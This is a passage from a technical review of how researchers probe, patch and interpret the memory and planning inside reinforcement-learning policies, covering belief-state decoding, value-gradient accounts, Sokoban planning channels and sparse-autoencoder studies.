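| Mountain Hike | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| Mountain Hike, unknown direction | 0.60 | 0.62 |

In the maze of length 50, no network with less than 5 bits of mutual information reached the maximum return, and the best networks had about 6.5 bits. The belief can carry at most $\log_2 102$, or 6.67 bits, because the agent can act in 102 states (51 positions with two possible signs each). Position accounts for 5.67 of these bits and the sign for one, so a network that tracked its position perfectly but forgot the sign could have 5.67 bits and still have to guess at the junction.

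The networks probably tracked position because they had to output value estimates. With a discount factor of 0.98 and a reward of 4, the value of the best action rises from about 1.46 at the start of the corridor to 4 at the junction, so a network that estimates this value has to encode how far the agent has come. A policy that only outputs actions doesn't need this information, because the agent can keep walking until it sees the junction.

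The correlation with return could also arise because better agents visit more states. An agent that never gets far from the start visits few states, so its belief varies little and the mutual information must be low, however good its memory is. Lambrechts and colleagues partly ruled this out by measuring mutual information on histories produced by other policies, including one that acted completely at random. The mutual information still rose during training, though it was lower when actions were more random. The random policy doesn't improve, so the rise on its histories cannot come from visiting more states.

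The study's best evidence that the memory is selective comes from adding variables that drift at random and have no effect on reward. The agent received noisy readings of them along with its normal observations. During training, the GRU's mutual information with the belief about the relevant variables rose, while its mutual information with the belief about the irrelevant ones fell. Both trends continued long after the agent had found the optimal policy, and the other recurrent cells gave similar results. However, with four irrelevant variables in the T-maze, the trained memory still contained more information about them than about the maze, because there was much more to know about them.

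All these measurements concern what the hidden state encodes. Lambrechts and colleagues did not change the encoded belief to see whether the agent's actions would change.

### Maps in the memory of blind agents

In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) looked for estimates of hidden surroundings in a much larger task. Their agents had to reach a given point in simulated copies of real houses. The agents had no camera or touch sensor and received only the position of the goal and their own position and heading relative to the start at each step, so the walls and rooms were hidden from them. Their memory was an LSTM with three layers of 512 units.

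The agents reached the goal in 95.1% of episodes in houses they had not trained in. They scored 62.9 out of 100 for route efficiency. This measure gives a failed episode zero and a successful one the length of the shortest route as a percentage of the length of the route taken. A hand-written wall-following method scored 46, even though it was told the better direction at every wall.

A blind agent can detect a wall only by trying to move forward and failing. A linear probe on the agent's memory identified with 98% accuracy whether the last action had caused a collision. The probe was still 96% accurate when it used only 10 of the 3,072 numbers in the memory.

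Wijmans and colleagues then trained a larger decoder to draw a floor plan from the agent's memory at the end of an episode, showing the walkable space within 2.5 metres of the agent's path. They scored each plan by dividing the area it shared with the true plan by the area covered by either plan. The average was 32.5%, against 12.5% for decoders trained on the memory of an untrained LSTM that had received the same observations. When an agent had walked along one wall, the decoder often drew another wall parallel to it, as in a corridor. The agent had not touched that second wall, so the decoder must have relied partly on what it had learned about houses. The comparison with the untrained LSTM helps control for this, because both decoders could learn the same facts about houses.

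To test whether the memory was useful for navigation, the researchers copied it into a second agent trained to start from such memories, and gave that agent the same trip. The second agent's efficiency was 85.0, compared with 62.9 for the first. This gap overstates the value of the memory, because second agents that started with an empty memory, or with one from an untrained network, also beat the first agent, scoring only about 13 points below 85.0. One reason is that the test left out trips on which the first agent had failed. The 13 points better reflect what the trained memory added. With it, the second agent cut out detours and took shortcuts through places the first agent had never visited. It did equally well on the return trip.

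The transplant is an intervention, and it shows that the memory contains information an agent can use to navigate. It doesn't show that the first agent used the same information, because the second agent learned how to use these memories during its own training. Wijmans and colleagues also rebuilt the first agent's memory from only its latest observation, and the agent's success fell almost to zero. The first agent therefore depends on its past, but it may depend on something simpler than a map, such as which side the last wall was on. A more direct test would be to replace part of its memory mid-trip with the memory of a different layout and see whether it changes course to suit that layout.

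The same decoding gave mixed results for agents with a depth camera. The trained memory scored slightly lower than the untrained one on shared area (40.1% against 42.9%), but higher on accuracy averaged over free and blocked places (61.8% against 53.1%). Wijmans and colleagues suggest that agents with good vision can manage without a detailed map. That would fit the hypothesis, since an agent doesn't need to remember what it can see again when it matters. The blind agents' memories were also selective, as decoders were worse at recovering an agent's past positions if those positions were on a detour.

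### Belief geometry in transformers that predict tokens

The most detailed evidence of beliefs inside a network comes from transformers that researchers trained to predict the next token in a sequence, not to act. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, generated the sequences with hidden Markov models. These resemble POMDPs without actions or rewards: a hidden state changes at random and emits a token at each step. If $\eta$ is a row of probabilities for the hidden states, and $T^{(x)}$ contains the probabilities of emitting token $x$ while moving from one state to another, the belief after observing $x$ is

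$$\eta'=\frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf 1}$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones. This is Bayes' rule again.

One of the processes Shai and colleagues studied has three hidden states, so each belief is a set of three probabilities that can be plotted as a point in a triangle. The beliefs that can occur form an intricate fractal. They used linear regression to predict the three probabilities from the 64 numbers in the transformer's final residual stream, and the predictions reproduced the fractal. The result held when they fitted the regression on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression placed every point near the centre of the triangle.

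Another process repeatedly emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the two differ. It has 36 possible beliefs, some of which give the same probabilities for the next token but different ones for later tokens. The regression could recover these beliefs from all the layers together but not from any single layer. Distances between the decoded beliefs matched distances between the true beliefs with an $R^2$ of 0.95, but matched differences in next-token probabilities with an $R^2$ of only 0.31. The transformer therefore kept information that matters only for predicting later tokens. A probe of only a policy's last layer, just before it chooses an action, could miss such information.

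Bayes' rule updates one belief into the next, but an attention layer processes all past tokens at once. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, studied how a transformer with one layer copes with this on the three-state process. They found that attention starts from the probabilities before any evidence and adds a separate correction for each past token $z_s$:

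$$\Pr(S_t)+\sum_{s\le t}\big[\Pr(S_t\mid z_s)-\Pr(S_t)\big]$$

If the sign in a T-maze reads correctly 90% of the time, one glimpse of "left" raises the probability of left from 0.5 to 0.9. Adding that increase of 0.4 again for a second glimpse gives 1.3, which is not a valid probability. Bayes' rule gives 0.988. In the trained transformer, the activations after attention formed a different fractal from the true beliefs, and the feed-forward layer then turned it into something close to the correct one. So the activations partway through a network may contain the evidence for a belief before the network has combined it correctly.

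In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) tested whether a transformer uses the beliefs it encodes. They simulated pairs of simple random machines, each taking the other's output as its input, and trained a transformer to predict their joint output. They call the machines agents, but the transformer only observed them. For one pair, linear probes recovered the belief about each machine's hidden state with an $R^2$ of at least 0.992, and the two beliefs lay in separate parts of the residual stream.

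Ehrlich and colleagues then replaced the encoded belief about one machine with a belief from a different sequence. If the transformer used this part of its activations, its predictions should have changed to those that Bayes' rule gives for the new belief. The edit closed about 98% of the gap between the original predictions and the ones Bayes' rule gives, and partly replacing the belief gave predictions in between. They report that the method did not work for every process they tried.

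These studies show that transformers can learn to encode beliefs and, in at least some cases, use them. They are weaker evidence about policies, which can perform well even when their probabilities are inaccurate. A network that predicts tokens loses accuracy whenever one of its probabilities is wrong, but a policy that turns left at both 0.55 and 0.99 performs the same if it mistakes one for the other.

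### The hidden state as a value gradient

Leeftink, Hinne and van Gerven (2026), in *Hidden States as Value Gradients*, propose instead that in tasks with continuous movement, the memory needs to track only the gradient of the value function, which is how much the future penalty would change if the state were slightly different. For a balancing robot, the memory would track how much the penalty would change if the robot leaned a little further, rather than the angle itself.

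Their argument starts from Pontryagin's minimum principle, a condition that every optimal way of controlling a system has to meet. Let the state change at the rate $\dot x=f(x)+g(x)u$, where $u$ is the action, and let the cost at each moment be $q(x)+c(u)$. The principle adds a vector $\lambda$, the co-state, and combines everything in one function:

$$\mathcal H=q(x)+c(u)+\lambda^\top\big(f(x)+g(x)u\big)$$

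At each moment, the best action is the one that makes $\mathcal H$ smallest. Along an optimal path, $\lambda$ equals the gradient of the value function wherever that gradient exists, and it changes at the rate

$$\dot\lambda=-\nabla_xq-(\nabla_x\dot x)\,\lambda$$

Here $\lambda$ appears only to the first power, as the hidden state does in a linear recurrent layer. If the penalty on an action $u$ is $\tfrac12u^\top Ru$, the best action is $u=-R^{-1}g(x)^\top\lambda$, which is also linear in $\lambda$. A linear recurrent network could therefore store the co-state in its hidden state, as $h=M\lambda$ for a fixed matrix $M$, and calculate the best action from it. Leeftink and colleagues prove that this works if the agent observes the full state and the network has the right weights and starting value. The LRU and many state-space models have this linear form, but the GRU and LSTM do not because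 their gates depend on the hidden state.

Leeftink and colleagues give an exact result under partial observability for linear systems with quadratic costs and Gaussian noise. The best estimate of the co-state in these systems is $P\hat x$, where $\hat x$ is the mean of the belief and $P$ is a fixed matrix that depends on the dynamics and costs. Since $P$ is invertible, a linear probe can decode $P\hat x$ exactly as well as $\hat x$, and no probing experiment on such a system could distinguish the account that the hidden state encodes the belief from the account that it encodes the co-state. Leeftink and colleagues describe the two accounts as "nested rather than opposed", because the co-state is the part of the belief that the action depends on.

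They looked for a difference in a non-linear oscillator with two variables, which the agent had to bring to rest while observing only one of them. They calculated the optimal path and co-state from 500 starting points, trained policies with ten random seeds, and fitted a linear map from the 64 hidden units to the co-state. They also fitted a linear map from the true state to the co-state, which had an $R^2$ of 0.87 on the optimal paths. They treated this $R^2$ as the ceiling for a memory that only tracks the state, and recalculated it for the states that each policy visited. The table shows how far the $R^2$ for the hidden states was above or below the ceiling. The minGRU and minLSTM are simplified cells whose gates do not depend on the hidden state, and S6 is a state-space model whose update depends on the input.

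| Cell | Trained on reward only | Trained with an added co-state loss |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | −0.140 | +0.066 |
| GRU | +0.003 | +0.088 |
| minGRU | +0.024 | +0.055 |
| minLSTM | +0.003 | +0.060 |
| LRU | +0.008 | +0.033 |
| S6 | +0.049 | +0.060 |

When trained on reward alone, only S6 was clearly above the ceiling. The added loss pushed the hidden state towards the value gradient of the critic, the network that estimates returns during training. With this loss, every cell except the LRU was clearly above the ceiling. It also raised the returns of all three cells that Leeftink and colleagues tried on two simulated humanoid robots, though only slightly for S6. The value gradient therefore looks like a useful training target, but there is little sign here that ordinary training produces it in the hidden state.

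Even a score above the ceiling does not prove that the hidden state encodes value. The ceiling applies only to a hidden state that encodes the true state linearly. The optimal co-state is a function of the state and the time, so a hidden state that also encoded squares and cubes of the true state could exceed the ceiling without encoding anything about value. A fairer comparison would give the linear map 64 random non-linear functions of the true state as inputs. The policies also calculated their actions linearly from the hidden state, and in this system the optimal action is −10 times one component of the co-state, limited to the range from −1 to 1. A good policy's hidden state would therefore encode part of the co-state just by encoding the next action.

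Switching the goal in the middle of an episode could separate the two accounts. Suppose the goal is always visible but the agent has to remember its own position. The switch immediately changes the value gradient but not the belief about position. A hidden state that encodes only position should therefore stay the same at the switch, and later layers should combine it with the new goal, whereas a hidden state that encodes the value gradient should change. The test works only if the layers that choose the action also receive the current observation. Otherwise, goal information has to pass through the hidden state under either account.

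Another test would use states that have the same value gradient but call for different actions later. For example, an agent might move at a constant speed towards an invisible mark, where it has to stop, and lose reward for every second it takes. An extra metre lowers the return by the same amount whether the mark is one metre away or five, so the value gradient is the same in both places. But the agent has to remember the distance to know when to stop, so its memory must contain more than the current value gradient.

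### Could the probe be doing the work?

The standard objection to probes is that a strong enough probe can learn to calculate the quantity it is meant to detect. The belief is a function of the history, so if a hidden state merely stored the history, a large neural network trained as a probe could learn Bayes' rule and calculate the correct belief even though the policy never did. In the parity task, such a probe could learn to count the ones in a stored string. The same objection applies to probes for other things, such as an agent's planned moves.

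This objection applies especially to mutual information, which measures what an ideal decoder could recover. A complete record of the history has as much mutual information with the belief as the belief has with itself. Lambrechts and colleagues' networks lost irrelevant information, which is evidence that they didn't keep a complete record, but it doesn't show that they calculated beliefs by anything like Bayes' rule. Shai and colleagues likewise note that they found the beliefs but didn't test how the transformer updates them.

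One reply is to run a control task, in which the researcher trains the same probe on labels irrelevant to the task, such as a random label for each maze state, and reports how much better the probe does on the real quantity. Even linear probes need this control. In a T-maze of length 50 without random moves, an agent that always walks straight to the junction produces only 102 different hidden states. If the memory has 256 units and these 102 vectors are linearly independent, a linear probe can fit any labels perfectly. New episodes would contain the same 102 hidden states, so testing on them would not reveal the problem, but the probe's equally good performance on random labels would. Shai and colleagues ran a similar check with shuffled beliefs. The regression failed on these, so it could not have produced the fractal by itself.

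Researchers can also limit the probe's capacity. A linear probe cannot calculate parity from a stored string, so if it decodes parity, the network must have done at least part of the calculation. But a linear probe can fail even when the network has calculated the quantity. The memory that Zhao and colleagues constructed holds the logarithm of the belief, and a linear map can recover the belief from it only approximately. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-picked weights that perfectly solves the task with two random bits, although its beliefs are not linearly decodable.

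Intervening along the probe's direction tests use as well as encoding. If a linear probe predicts a quantity as $w\cdot h+k$, the smallest change to the hidden state that makes the probe output $v$ is

$$h'=h+\frac{v-(w\cdot h+k)}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

The researcher then continues the episode from $h'$ and checks whether the action changes as it would if the quantity were actually $v$. If it does, the policy uses something that lies along $w$.

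The policy may still use the quantity even if the edit leaves the action unchanged. Suppose two hidden units both store the sign, as +1 for left and −1 for right, and the policy relies only on the second. A probe with $w=(1,0)$ and $k=0$ decodes the sign correctly. Editing the state along this direction to change left to right turns (1, 1) into (−1, 1). The probe now outputs "right", but the agent still turns left because the edit did not change the second unit. The edited state also never occurs in normal play, so it may affect the policy in ways unrelated to the sign.

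Copying the encoded value from a real sequence, as Ehrlich and colleagues did, keeps at least the inserted part realistic. In a policy, one could take two episodes with opposite signs and swap only the part of the hidden state that encodes the sign. The action probabilities in each episode should then match those in the other before the swap, and swapping a part that encodes something unrelated should leave the turn unchanged.

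## Can a policy's computation be traced through its activations and weights?

Swapping an encoded belief can show that a network uses it, but not how the network calculated it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out the calculation by finding which parts of the network are involved, what each part contributes and how the weights connect them. One of the most detailed accounts of a recurrent policy concerns a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban.

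### The game and the network

In Sokoban, the player walks around a warehouse and pushes boxes onto marked targets. The player cannot pull a box, so one push into a corner can make the level unsolvable. The standard levels have four boxes and four targets on a board of 10 × 10 squares, with walls around the edge. The player gets a reward of 10 for solving a level and 1 for each box pushed onto a target, but loses 1 if a box comes off a target and 0.1 for every step.

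The network, called DRC(3,3), has a design that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. Its memory consists of three convolutional LSTM layers. In such a layer, the hidden state is a stack of grids, called channels, with one number for each square of the board. Each layer has 32 channels, so there are 96 in all. The update is

$$c\leftarrow f\odot c+i\odot j,\qquad h=o\odot\tanh(c)$$

where $c$ is the cell state and $h$ the hidden state. To get $f$, $i$, $j$ and $o$, the layer adds up convolutions of the encoded screen, another layer's output and its own last hidden state, then applies a squashing function. A convolution computes the new number at a square from that square and its eight neighbours, with the same small set of weights, the kernel, everywhere on the board. One convolution can therefore move information by only one square.

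For every move, the network runs through the three layers three times, feeding the third layer's output into the first on the next pass, so there are nine layers of computation between the screen and the action. A feed-forward readout then produces the action probabilities. The network has 1.29 million parameters, about 0.8 million of them in the readout. It learned from rewards alone, without a built-in model of the game or a search procedure.

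### Pausing to plan

The network solves more levels if it gets extra time before its first move. Researchers provide this time by showing it the same screen repeatedly and ignoring the actions it chooses. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports that six of these "thinking steps" raise the success rate by 4.7%.

They also noticed that the agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. They recorded 13,702 cycles on levels of medium difficulty, and most began in the first five steps. They suggest that the agent has learned to do this to gain time for planning. Giving the agent six thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of the early cycles. When they replaced a cycle with the same number of thinking steps, the agent then followed its original route for at least 30 steps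 in at least 60% of levels.

They trained linear probes on the hidden and cell states to see what happens during a pause. One probe predicts, for each square, whether a box will later leave it and in which direction. It had an F1 score of 86.4 out of 100 and could predict over 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead. Its predictions for all the squares form a plan. At the start of a cycle, the F1 score was 51.1, compared with 68.1 at matched times outside cycles. It then rose by 0.96 points per step during cycles and 0.60 outside them. The two distributions overlap, so some cycles may be accidental.

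The researchers then edited the activations to make the probe predict a different direction. The box moved accordingly in 49.3% of cases. The success rate was 82.5% when they tried all three other directions and counted a success if any of them worked without obviously trapping the box. A similar probe for the agent's own path had an F1 score of 72.3, but edits based on it succeeded in only 7.1% of cases, or 20.7% by the more generous measure. The agent's path was therefore easy to decode, but editing the activations that the probe used did not reliably control it.

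### Plans that grow from both ends

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained another DRC(3,3) and used smaller probes, each of which received only the 32 cell-state values of one layer at one square. Similar probes on the raw screen did much worse, which suggests that the network, not the probes, had calculated the future moves.

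Bush and colleagues decoded the network's plan after each pass through the layers. Routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time. Sometimes the network began a direct route that turned out to be blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. They compare this to bidirectional search, which explores from the start and the goal until the two explorations meet. At this stage, the evidence for an algorithm came mainly from example levels.

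Bush and colleagues tested whether the plans guide behaviour in two sets of 200 levels. Each level had a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the activations at the squares on the short route, and its vector for the correct direction to those at the start of the long route. The edits targeted the agent's path in one set and a box's path in the other. The table shows how often the agent solved the level by the long route. The control edits used vectors from untrained probes.

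| Layer edited | Agent's path (%) | Control (%) | Box's path (%) | Control (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The control edits often worked too, and their success varied greatly from one random probe to another, so the evidence is the difference between the columns. The researchers also had to repeat the edit to the short route at every step. In the 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues found that the network usually formed a better plan once they stopped editing, which is possible because the whole board is still on the screen.

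### Reading the channels directly

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected all 96 channels of the 2024 network without using probes and found that many represent a direction of movement. For example, a "box right" channel has high activations at the squares from which a box will later be pushed right. The channels can be read directly because the gates leave little freedom in the choice of coordinates. Each channel also lines up with the board, apart from a shift of a square or two.

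| Group | What the channels represent | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | Future path of a box in one direction | 20 |
| Agent movement | Future path of the agent in one direction | 10 |
| Combined path | Paths in two or more directions | 29 |
| Grid next action | Next move, marked at the agent's square | 4 |
| Pooled next action | Next move, marked on all squares | 4 |
| Entity | Mostly the targets, sometimes boxes or the agent | 8 |
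| No label | Unknown | 21 |

The first three groups make up the 59 path channels. To check that these channels carry the plan from step to step, the researchers erased what the channels had stored and counted how many levels the network still solved.

Setting a channel to zero removes its information, but if the channel is rarely zero, the network may fail because the input is unfamiliar and not because the information is missing. Suppose a channel holds $5+s$, where $s$ is +1 or −1, and the next layer subtracts 5 to recover $s$. If the channel is set to 0, the subtraction gives −5, which is five times larger in magnitude than any value it gave in training.

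The gentler method they used, called a single-step cache ablation, sets the earlier value of the chosen channels to zero, runs the network on the previous observation to recompute those channels, and uses the recomputed values in the current step. In the example, the channel would return to about 5, because the network adds the constant again, but an old value of $s$ would be gone. The channels still contain whatever the network can compute in one step from the screen and the other channels, but they can no longer store a plan for many steps.

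Erasing the memory of the 59 path channels in this way reduced the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 other channels. Erasing only 37 randomly chosen path channels, to match the size of the other group, reduced it by 41.3%, so group size does not explain most of the difference. The method may understate how much a group stores, because the recomputation can recover information from copies in the remaining channels.

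They also edited channels on 10,000 recorded steps to make the agent take a different action. An edit counted as successful if it could produce any of the alternative actions. The last two rows show the probes from 2024.

| What the researchers edited | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Pooled next-action channels | 99.7 |
| Grid next-action channels | 98.9 |
| Box- and agent-movement channels | 88.1 |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3 |
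| Agent-movement channels | 53.2 |
| Direction of the box probe | 82.5 |
| Direction of the agent probe | 20.7 |

The pooled next-action channels feed the readout, so their score of 99.7% confirms how the chosen action reaches the output, but not how the network selects it. The movement channels are better evidence about planning. The score for the agent-movement channels is lowered because the researchers included steps where the agent pushes a box, and these channels don't affect the action on those steps. The improvement over the probe is within the margins of error for boxes but large for the agent's path. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the probes had also given weight to channels that only correlate with the plan.

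### How the kernels build a path

Knowing what the channels represent made it possible to interpret the weights between them. The researchers began with the weights that connect the screen to the path channels. The encoder, which processes the screen first, has an arbitrary choice of coordinates, but it also has no squashing function. Its two convolutions and the one that follows can therefore be multiplied into a single kernel:

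$$A=W_{\text{gate}}\,W_2\,W_1$$

Any change of coordinates inside the encoder cancels out in this product. The combined kernels, each 9 × 9 squares, detect boxes, targets and the agent, and activate the first few squares of a path beside them.

Other kernels then extend the path. In the "box right" channel, one kernel copies activation from each square to the square on its right, so a path grows forward from a box. Another copies activation in the opposite direction, so a path grows back from a target. Kernels that connect the channels for different directions let the path turn, but they are weaker, so the path usually goes straight until something blocks it.

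Long paths are a problem because the activation can fade as the path extends. In a simplified version where each extension multiplies the activation by 0.9, about 21% is left after 15 squares and 4% after 30. The real network's path activations also faded with distance, and it failed on simple zig-zag levels larger than 15 × 15. Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the kernels that maintain the hidden state by 1.2, and the network then solved zig-zag levels up to 25 × 25. (They had to replace the readout, which accepts only boards of the original size.) In the simplified version, this raises the factor from 0.9 to 1.08, so the activation no longer fades, and the squashing function keeps it from growing without limit. Larger increases could make the real activations chaotic. Such a simple change to the weights fixed the failure, which is good evidence for this part of the account.

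Walls and other obstacles put negative values into the path channels. These values stop a path from growing, and the extension kernels carry them back along the path, weakening it until another route can replace it. This gives the network a form of backtracking. In one level, the researchers made the negative values at a wall positive, and the network planned a route straight through the wall. They tried the same change on cases from 512 levels in which part of a path had suddenly weakened next to a negative value. It prevented the weakening in 85.1% of cases for channels that store moves more than about ten steps ahead, but in only 48.9% for the short-term channels, which store nearer moves. The researchers suggest that negative values in the short-term channels also have other functions.

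The policy chooses between routes using its short-term channels. Those for different directions inhibit each other at the same square, so the strongest direction suppresses the others. In a level with two equally good routes, removing the connections between "box down" and "box right" left both routes active.

### Is this search?

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search. They defined search as generating several plans, evaluating their outcomes and choosing the one with the highest value, and they found no probe that could decode a plan's value. Later analysis of the weights showed that partial plans do compete.

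However, the competition seems to favour the path that connects to the target first, and does not directly compare rewards. In a test described in the 2025 study, researchers placed two unfinished paths in the hidden state, one 13 squares long and the other 7. The network chose the longer path when both were two squares short of the target, but the shorter one when the longer path had three squares to go and the shorter had two. The first path to connect is normally also the shortest, because all paths grow at about the same speed.

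Taufeeque and colleagues present the network as a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that pursues a goal through internal reasoning. They argue that path activations act somewhat like estimates of value, since targets strengthen a path and obstacles weaken it. Whether the label fits depends on whether competition between growing paths counts as evaluating them. Under the 2024 definition it fits only loosely, because the network doesn't always choose the path with the highest return.

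### How much of the network this explains

Taufeeque and colleagues describe their work as partial. They labelled 75 of the 96 channels, and a label covers only some of what a channel does. They used a linear regression to predict the channels from the objects on the board and the future moves, and the correlation was 66.4% for box-movement channels, 50.8% for agent-movement channels and 48.0% for combined channels. If these are ordinary correlation coefficients, squaring them gives the share of the variation that the labels account for, about 44%, 26% and 23%. They consider the correlations lower bounds because the regression leaves out rejected routes and the gradual growth of a path. But the correlation for the unlabelled channels was 40.2%, not far below that for the combined channels.

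Researchers call the part of a network that produces a certain behaviour a circuit. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a paper on a software toolkit for finding circuits, gives the usual test of whether a circuit is faithful, which is to disable everything outside it and check whether the behaviour remains. Erasing the memory of the 37 non-path channels approximates this test, and it lowered the solve rate by only 10.5%. However, those channels could still compute within each step, and the path channels kept all their trained weights, including any whose function nobody has explained.

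A stricter test would be to write a program that uses only the described steps and compare its moves with the network's. The researchers do not yet have all the rules this program would need. They cannot explain how the agent decides to switch from one box to another, or why a small change to an obstacle sometimes makes it choose a different route.

Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, also had path channels and extension kernels, and most showed the same inhibition between directions, so the main findings do not depend on a single training run. The researchers found the channels in these networks with an automatic method, which matched their manual labels for movement channels with an F1 score of 73.7%.

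### A puzzle with nothing hidden

Sokoban is fully observed, as Bush and colleagues state, so a policy without memory could in principle always find the best move. The recurrent layers help by giving the network more time to compute. Thinking steps show this, because the network solves more levels when the screen is repeated, even though the repeated screen contains no new information. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a ResNet, a convolutional network without recurrent layers.

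These studies therefore trace calculated results that the network stores and reuses, not its memory of a fact that is no longer visible, such as the sign in a T-maze. An analyst can lay a Sokoban channel over the board to see what it marks. Memory of the sign is harder to study in this respect, because the sign is no longer on the screen and its code in the hidden state need not resemble anything in the maze.

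A T-maze policy that loses its memory of the sign cannot recover it, but a Sokoban network that loses its plan can make a new one from the screen. This may be why the Sokoban network still solved many levels without the memory of its path channels. A useful next experiment would be to train a DRC network on a version of Sokoban that hides the targets after the first few moves. The cache ablation could then show which channels store the targets' positions, and the kernels between those channels might show how the network preserves the positions.

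### Tracing a transformer policy

In a transformer, researchers look for the attention heads and layers that carry information from the past. A common method is activation patching. In the T-maze, one would run the policy with a left sign, replace the output of one head with its output from a run with a right sign, and measure the change in $D$, the score for turning left minus the score for turning right:

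$$\text{effect}=\frac{D_{\text{left}}-D_{\text{patched}}}{D_{\text{left}}-D_{\text{right}}}$$

If $D$ is 4 with a left sign, −4 with a right sign and −2 after the replacement, the effect is 6/8, or 0.75. Replacing that head's output alone produces three quarters of the change that swapping the sign would. The effects of different heads don't have to add up to 1, because later layers can combine the heads' outputs non-linearly.

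Joseph Bloom and Paul Colognese's *Decision Transformer Interpretability* (2023) was an early study of a transformer policy. The policy had to cross a grid to a goal while avoiding obstacles that moved at random. Its network had one layer with two attention heads and used vectors of 128 numbers. Its only inputs were the desired return and the current view, which covered just part of the grid, so it had no memory. Versions with three or nine steps of context had performed less reliably.

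The design left out the usual normalisation, so the preference for one action over another was a simple sum of contributions from the network's parts:

$$\ell_{\text{forward}}-\ell_{\text{right}}=(w_{\text{forward}}-w_{\text{right}})\cdot\sum_k r_k$$

Here $r_k$ is what part $k$ adds to the residual stream, and the $w$ vectors convert the stream into action scores. In an example with a high desired return, replacing one head's output with its average raised the probability of walking into an obstacle from about 0 to 0.9. In another example, the desired return was −1 and the agent normally avoided the goal. Replacing the other head's output raised the probability of entering the goal from about 0 to 0.48. These are single examples, and replacing a head's output also changed what the feed-forward layer contributed. Bloom called the results a proof of concept, not rigorous evidence.

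### Features of a hidden rule

A more recent study concerns a transformer that does have to infer something hidden from its history. Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a policy on the Game of Hidden Rules. The agent clears a board of nine objects by putting each one in the correct bucket. One of two rules applies throughout an episode:

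| Shape | Bucket under rule 1 | Bucket under rule 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | 0 | 1 |
| Star | 1 | 3 |
| Square | 2 | 0 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 |

The agent never sees which rule applies, only whether the game accepts each move. The two rules never allow the same move for any shape, so the result of any move that fits one of them reveals which rule applies. As in the T-maze, the agent then has to remember a single bit. In the examples the researchers show, it starts by following rule 2 and switches if the game rejects its first move. Its weights are fixed during these episodes, so the change must come from the history in its input.

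The policy has six layers, vectors of 256 numbers and a window of eight past rounds. To interpret its activations, Tan and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a network that tries to undo superposition. It turns an activation vector $x$ into a longer code $z$, in which most entries are zero, and reconstructs $x$ from that code. Its basic training loss is

$$\lVert\hat x-x\rVert^2+\beta\sum_i|z_i|$$

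where $\hat x$ is the reconstruction and a larger $\beta$ leaves fewer entries active. The hope is that each entry, or feature, will represent one thing. One feature was most active at the start of episodes in which the agent put circles in bucket 1. Those moves succeeded about half the time, as one would expect from an agent testing rule 2.

For each shape and bucket, the researchers selected a group of features that were each at least 80% precise, meaning that the agent chose that shape or bucket at least 80% of the time when the feature was active. On average, at least one feature in the group was active in 89.2% of the decisions where the agent chose that shape or bucket. But when any feature in a group was active, the agent made the matching choice only 61.7% of the time, and 51.3% for buckets. A group can be less precise than its members because they may be active in the same correct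 cases but different incorrect ones.

These measurements cover only the shape and bucket that the agent chose, which are parts of its action, and do not test for a feature that represents the rule. The autoencoder's full training loss also favored accurate predictions of the policy's action scores, which made action-related features more likely. Tan and colleagues report no interventions, so it is unknown whether the policy uses the features. To test this, one could change the recorded result of the first move from "rejected" to "accepted", find the features that respond, and then change only those features to see whether the agent switches rules.

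### Larger policies

Researchers have also applied sparse autoencoders to vision-language-action models, which control robots from camera images and written instructions. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) set one feature at a time to zero while the robot policy was running and measured the change in its success rate. In the OpenVLA policy, the top three features in one of the paper's rankings accounted for nearly all of the decline. This shows that the policy needs those features to succeed, but it doesn't show how the policy computes them.

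Other studies use features to find signs of failure. *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) separates features more active in a certain type of failure from those more active in successes. Such an association may help predict failures, but a feature can accompany a failure without causing it. Some of these policies are also of little use for studying memory, such as the one in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), which receives only the current image and a fixed instruction at each step.

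The studies of larger policies identify individual features, while the Sokoban work explains an algorithm made up of many features. The field's open problems listed by Barez and colleagues include scaling such analysis and transferring it to networks other than transformers. Automation can reduce the work of inspecting channels by eye, but the automatic method for Sokoban found path channels only because the researchers already knew to look for future moves.

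A network's layout, as well as its size, can make it hard to interpret. A GRU with 256 units has fewer than three times as many units as the Sokoban network has channels, but its units have no layout that matches the environment, so an analyst would have to guess what each one might represent before testing it.

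## How can one measure how far back a policy looks?

A policy's return can show that it needs memory, but not how many steps back that memory must reach. Ni and colleagues define a policy's memory length as the smallest number of recent steps that fully determines its action probabilities. For a trained GRU, this is usually the whole episode, because a trace of the first observation, however faint, stays in the hidden state. A useful measure therefore has to weight observations by how strongly they affect the action.

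### Counting bits in recorded behaviour

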